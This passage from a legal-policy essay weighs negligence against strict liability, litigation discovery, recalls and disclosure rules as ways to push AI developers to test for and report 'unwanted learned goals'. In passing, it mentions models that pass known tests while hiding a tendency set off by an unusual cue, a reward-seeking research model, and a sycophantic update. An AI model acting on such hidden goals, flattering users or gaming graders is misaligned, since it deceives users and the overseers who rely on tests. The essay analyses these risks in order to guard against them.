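If a cheap repair exists, the developer tests under either strict liability or negligence. If none exists, a developer under strict liability skips the test, although society would be better off with it. A developer under negligence still has a reason to test, because testing frees it from paying for the cases that the test misses.

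Negligence could easily lose this advantage. If juries excused the missing test half the time, skipping it would cost only $2 million, and a developer with no repair available would skip it. Strict liability fails only because victims cannot trace some of the harm. If they could trace all of it, skipping the test would cost $10 million and testing would cost $7.4 million, so a strictly liable developer would test too. Rules that make developers keep logs may therefore matter as much as the choice between the two standards.

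### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also bring out information, by forcing a company to hand over its records. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, argue that negligence brings out information better than strict liability does. They try to explain why physicians' organizations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability in the 1990s, when several countries were reconsidering their malpractice laws. They argue that insurance pays a physician's damages but cannot restore her reputation after a trial about whether she was competent.

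In a negligence case, lawyers ask what the defendant knew, when it knew, and how its conduct compared with that of its peers, whereas under strict liability they mostly ask what harm occurred and whether the defendant caused it. Only the answers to the negligence questions give outsiders much evidence of whether the harm was avoidable and likely to recur. Those answers can become public even if the case never reaches a verdict. The *Chicago Tribune* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for an investigation of dangerous cribs and car seats that relied on depositions from suits the parents had settled.

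Product claims often raise the same questions as negligence, as Jacob and Shapira point out, because juries in design and warning cases usually look at the maker's choices. The suits over ChatGPT's design could therefore reveal a good deal about OpenAI however the claims are labeled. A manufacturing claim would reveal less, since the man with chest pain would need only the transcript and the specification to prove it. The public would still learn whether a developer's model does what the developer says. Shapira, Jacob and Kaplan (2024), in *An Information-Production Theory of Contract Law*, find a similar benefit in strict liability for broken contracts, which exposes parties that tend to promise too much.

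Jacob and Shapira would apply negligence to new technologies such as self-driving cars, where most scholars favor a stricter rule. They cite a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Early reports blamed the car, and Tesla's shares fell by 3%. Seven months later, the federal car-safety regulator found no defect and attributed the crash to the driver, who had ignored repeated warnings to take control. This inquiry into fault corrected the public's first impression. A regulator carried it out rather than a plaintiff, but Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators have limited resources and are judged by the cases they bring and the fines they collect.

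They also concede that the argument fails if potential victims can't act on the information. Hikers do not look up which hunters are reckless before choosing a trail. A company whose server a coding agent attacks is in the same position, because it did not choose the agent. But the agent's customers, the developer's employees and regulators could still react to what a trial revealed.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has some force but would still let a jury infer carelessness from a malfunction. He cites the early suits against OpenAI as evidence that plaintiffs would keep investigating anyway. Several complaints allege that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week. These are allegations, but they show what lawyers think will persuade a jury. They are weaker evidence of what plaintiffs would do under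 that rule, because no court has yet told these plaintiffs that they can win without proving carelessness.

Much of what lawyers uncover never becomes public, since companies often settle in return for silence. Jacob and Shapira suggest automatically releasing the basic details of earlier cases once complaints about the same problem reach a set number, for example when a fifth family sues over one product. This could help expose unwanted goals, because a persistent tendency may look like an isolated mistake until someone compares the complaints.

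### Recalls, repairs and side effects

Carmakers have faced both lawsuits and a safety regulator for decades. Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, studied how often lawyers rather than officials uncover defects. According to a summary in the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation’s Safety Role* (2019), recalls that followed litigation were on average four times as large as other recalls, and most of them involved more dangerous defects. The study also examined six recalls in detail, including those for General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags, and found that lawsuits had exposed defects whose existence or extent makers, regulators and the public had not known.

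The center campaigns for the right to sue. The averages don't prove that lawsuits caused the larger recalls, because lawyers prefer defects that have hurt many people, and these would lead to large recalls anyway. The six case histories are better evidence that lawyers find things that others miss. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) write that researchers understand little about how manufacturers decide on recalls, mainly because there is no data to analyze.

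Lawsuits may also make carmakers more guarded. A court held that General Motors had not given up the confidentiality of its lawyers' work by sharing information with the regulator during a recall. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) warned that other courts might disagree, and that the growth of lawsuits following recalls could leave manufacturers less free to talk to the regulator. The firm defends companies, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the concern is old. *Automotive Recall Campaigns* (1979) grew out of a recall letter that its author, a product-liability lawyer, received about his own Datsun, and considered what effect such a letter might have as evidence at a trial.

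Car companies report defects because the law requires it and the regulator can punish them. In 2020 US regulators settled with two makers of light vehicles over inaccurate recall reporting, and with a maker of heavy vehicles. Stout (2021) reports that the orders included a $210 million fine. Drug companies must likewise tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. Under the regulation, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

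The law already gives some protection to companies that fix a product after an accident. The federal rule against using later repairs as proof still lets a plaintiff use them for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the defendant denies it. California's Evidence Code also bars them as proof of negligence, as Advocate's *Subsequent remedial measures* explains. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to skip a repair, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep the repair out of evidence. If a developer retrained its model after the man's heart attack, he could therefore use the new version as evidence in his design claim, though not in his negligence claim.

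Experiments suggest that evidence of a later fix does affect juries. Chao and Santos showed more than 1,700 paid online volunteers a short video trial, about either a fall on a staircase or an allegedly defective snowboard, and varied whether the jurors learned of a later fix. The Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* reports that plaintiffs won more often in both experiments when jurors knew of the fix, but that the evidence seemed to lower damages in some cases. In one experiment, the effect shrank but did not disappear when jurors were told to disregard the fix and given the reason. Developers thus have some reason to fear a jury's reaction to a repair, although a company that fixes its product may also pay less when it loses.

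The protection would need adjusting for AI. In *Limiting Limited Liability*, McQuillan argues that courts should not exclude evidence of a measure merely because it came after the accident. Developers update their models so often that almost every accident is followed by some update, and most updates have nothing to do with the accident. Protecting all of them would hide evidence without encouraging any repairs.

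### What developers publish now

AI developers already publish more than would be expected if they considered only their narrow legal interests. OpenAI described its sycophantic update, the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins and the attack on Hugging Face in some detail. Publishing can also help developers in court. In its answer to the *Raine* complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough testing on users' mental health "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases".

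The company's candor has also hurt it, because several of the states suing it now cite its own admissions. Other developers can see that plaintiffs will use reported failures against them, even though published successes help their defense.

It is hard to tell from the published reports how much this discourages anyone. OpenAI's three accounts all described problems that users or the victim had already noticed. Much of the most candid research, such as Anthropic's work on a model trained to seek rewards, concerns models that no customer used. The reports don't show how many unwanted goals developers have found in commercial models and kept to themselves, or chosen not to look for.

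A system card is similarly limited because it lists only the tests that the developer ran and decided to publish, and a good score may mean only that the test was too easy. A card that listed only tests without a clear grader would have made Anthropic's reward-seeking model look safe.

### Paying developers to look

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could make developers pay more for failing to find problems. Under one version, a developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident. Under another, it would owe them only if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so. In the numerical example, doubling the damages for a skipped test would raise the cost of skipping it from $4 million to $8 million, so even a strictly liable developer with no repair available would test. The penalty works only if a victim can trace the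 harm and the developer can pay. The version that excuses reasonable steps would also require courts to decide in every case whether the developer took reasonable care, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Another proposal would impose extra damages on developers that had not hired competent and independent outsiders to look for the relevant kind of risk. A court can check this much more easily than it can judge whether a company's own staff searched in good faith. The rule depends on the outsiders being independent, but an evaluator who expects to lose access to a developer's models after a bad report may write a mild one. The developer would then avoid the extra damages without learning how serious the risk is.

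He would also consider making a developer's officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not employed such evaluators. This is aimed at companies that could never pay for the disaster they cause. Ramakrishnan worries that such a company, after learning of a huge harm but before losing the lawsuit over it, may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it is likely to go bankrupt anyway. Executives whose own savings are at stake would think harder before a disaster, but they might also hide one that had already begun.

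Under his last proposal, a developer and its executives would owe more after a catastrophe if they had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. Developers would then have a strong reason to study one another's published methods, and a safety-minded company could raise the standard for its rivals by publishing its own. But a precaution that suits one model may be useless or harmful in another, and a single unusual company could set the standard for the whole industry.

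All of these proposals make it riskier for developers not to know about unwanted goals. Legislators could also make it safer to look for them by protecting what developers report, as they do for drug companies. They could make reports to a regulator inadmissible as proof that a developer was at fault. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying test records, because otherwise a developer could keep its worst evidence from plaintiffs by reporting it. Excluding the report altogether would probably work better than admitting it and telling jurors to ignore it, given the mock jury results.

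Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate their models and give independent parties the power to check that they do. California and New York already require the largest developers to adopt and publish safety protocols, but neither state requires outside approval before a model is released. A duty to test applies even when victims can't trace the harm or the developer can't pay for it, which is when lawsuits give developers the least incentive to look for problems.

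Regulation could also make lawsuits more predictable. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts' mistakes scare companies away from useful activities, and that it can be worthwhile to gather information about risks in advance and base safety standards on it. In some situations they would let compliance with those standards replace liability entirely, and in others they would let it only reduce the penalties.

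For unwanted learned goals, the smaller concession seems safer. A regulator can require only the tests it knows about, and a model can pass them and still have a tendency that appears under an unusual cue. If passing gave complete protection, the developer would have no legal reason to look further, and looking further is the most likely way to find a hidden goal.
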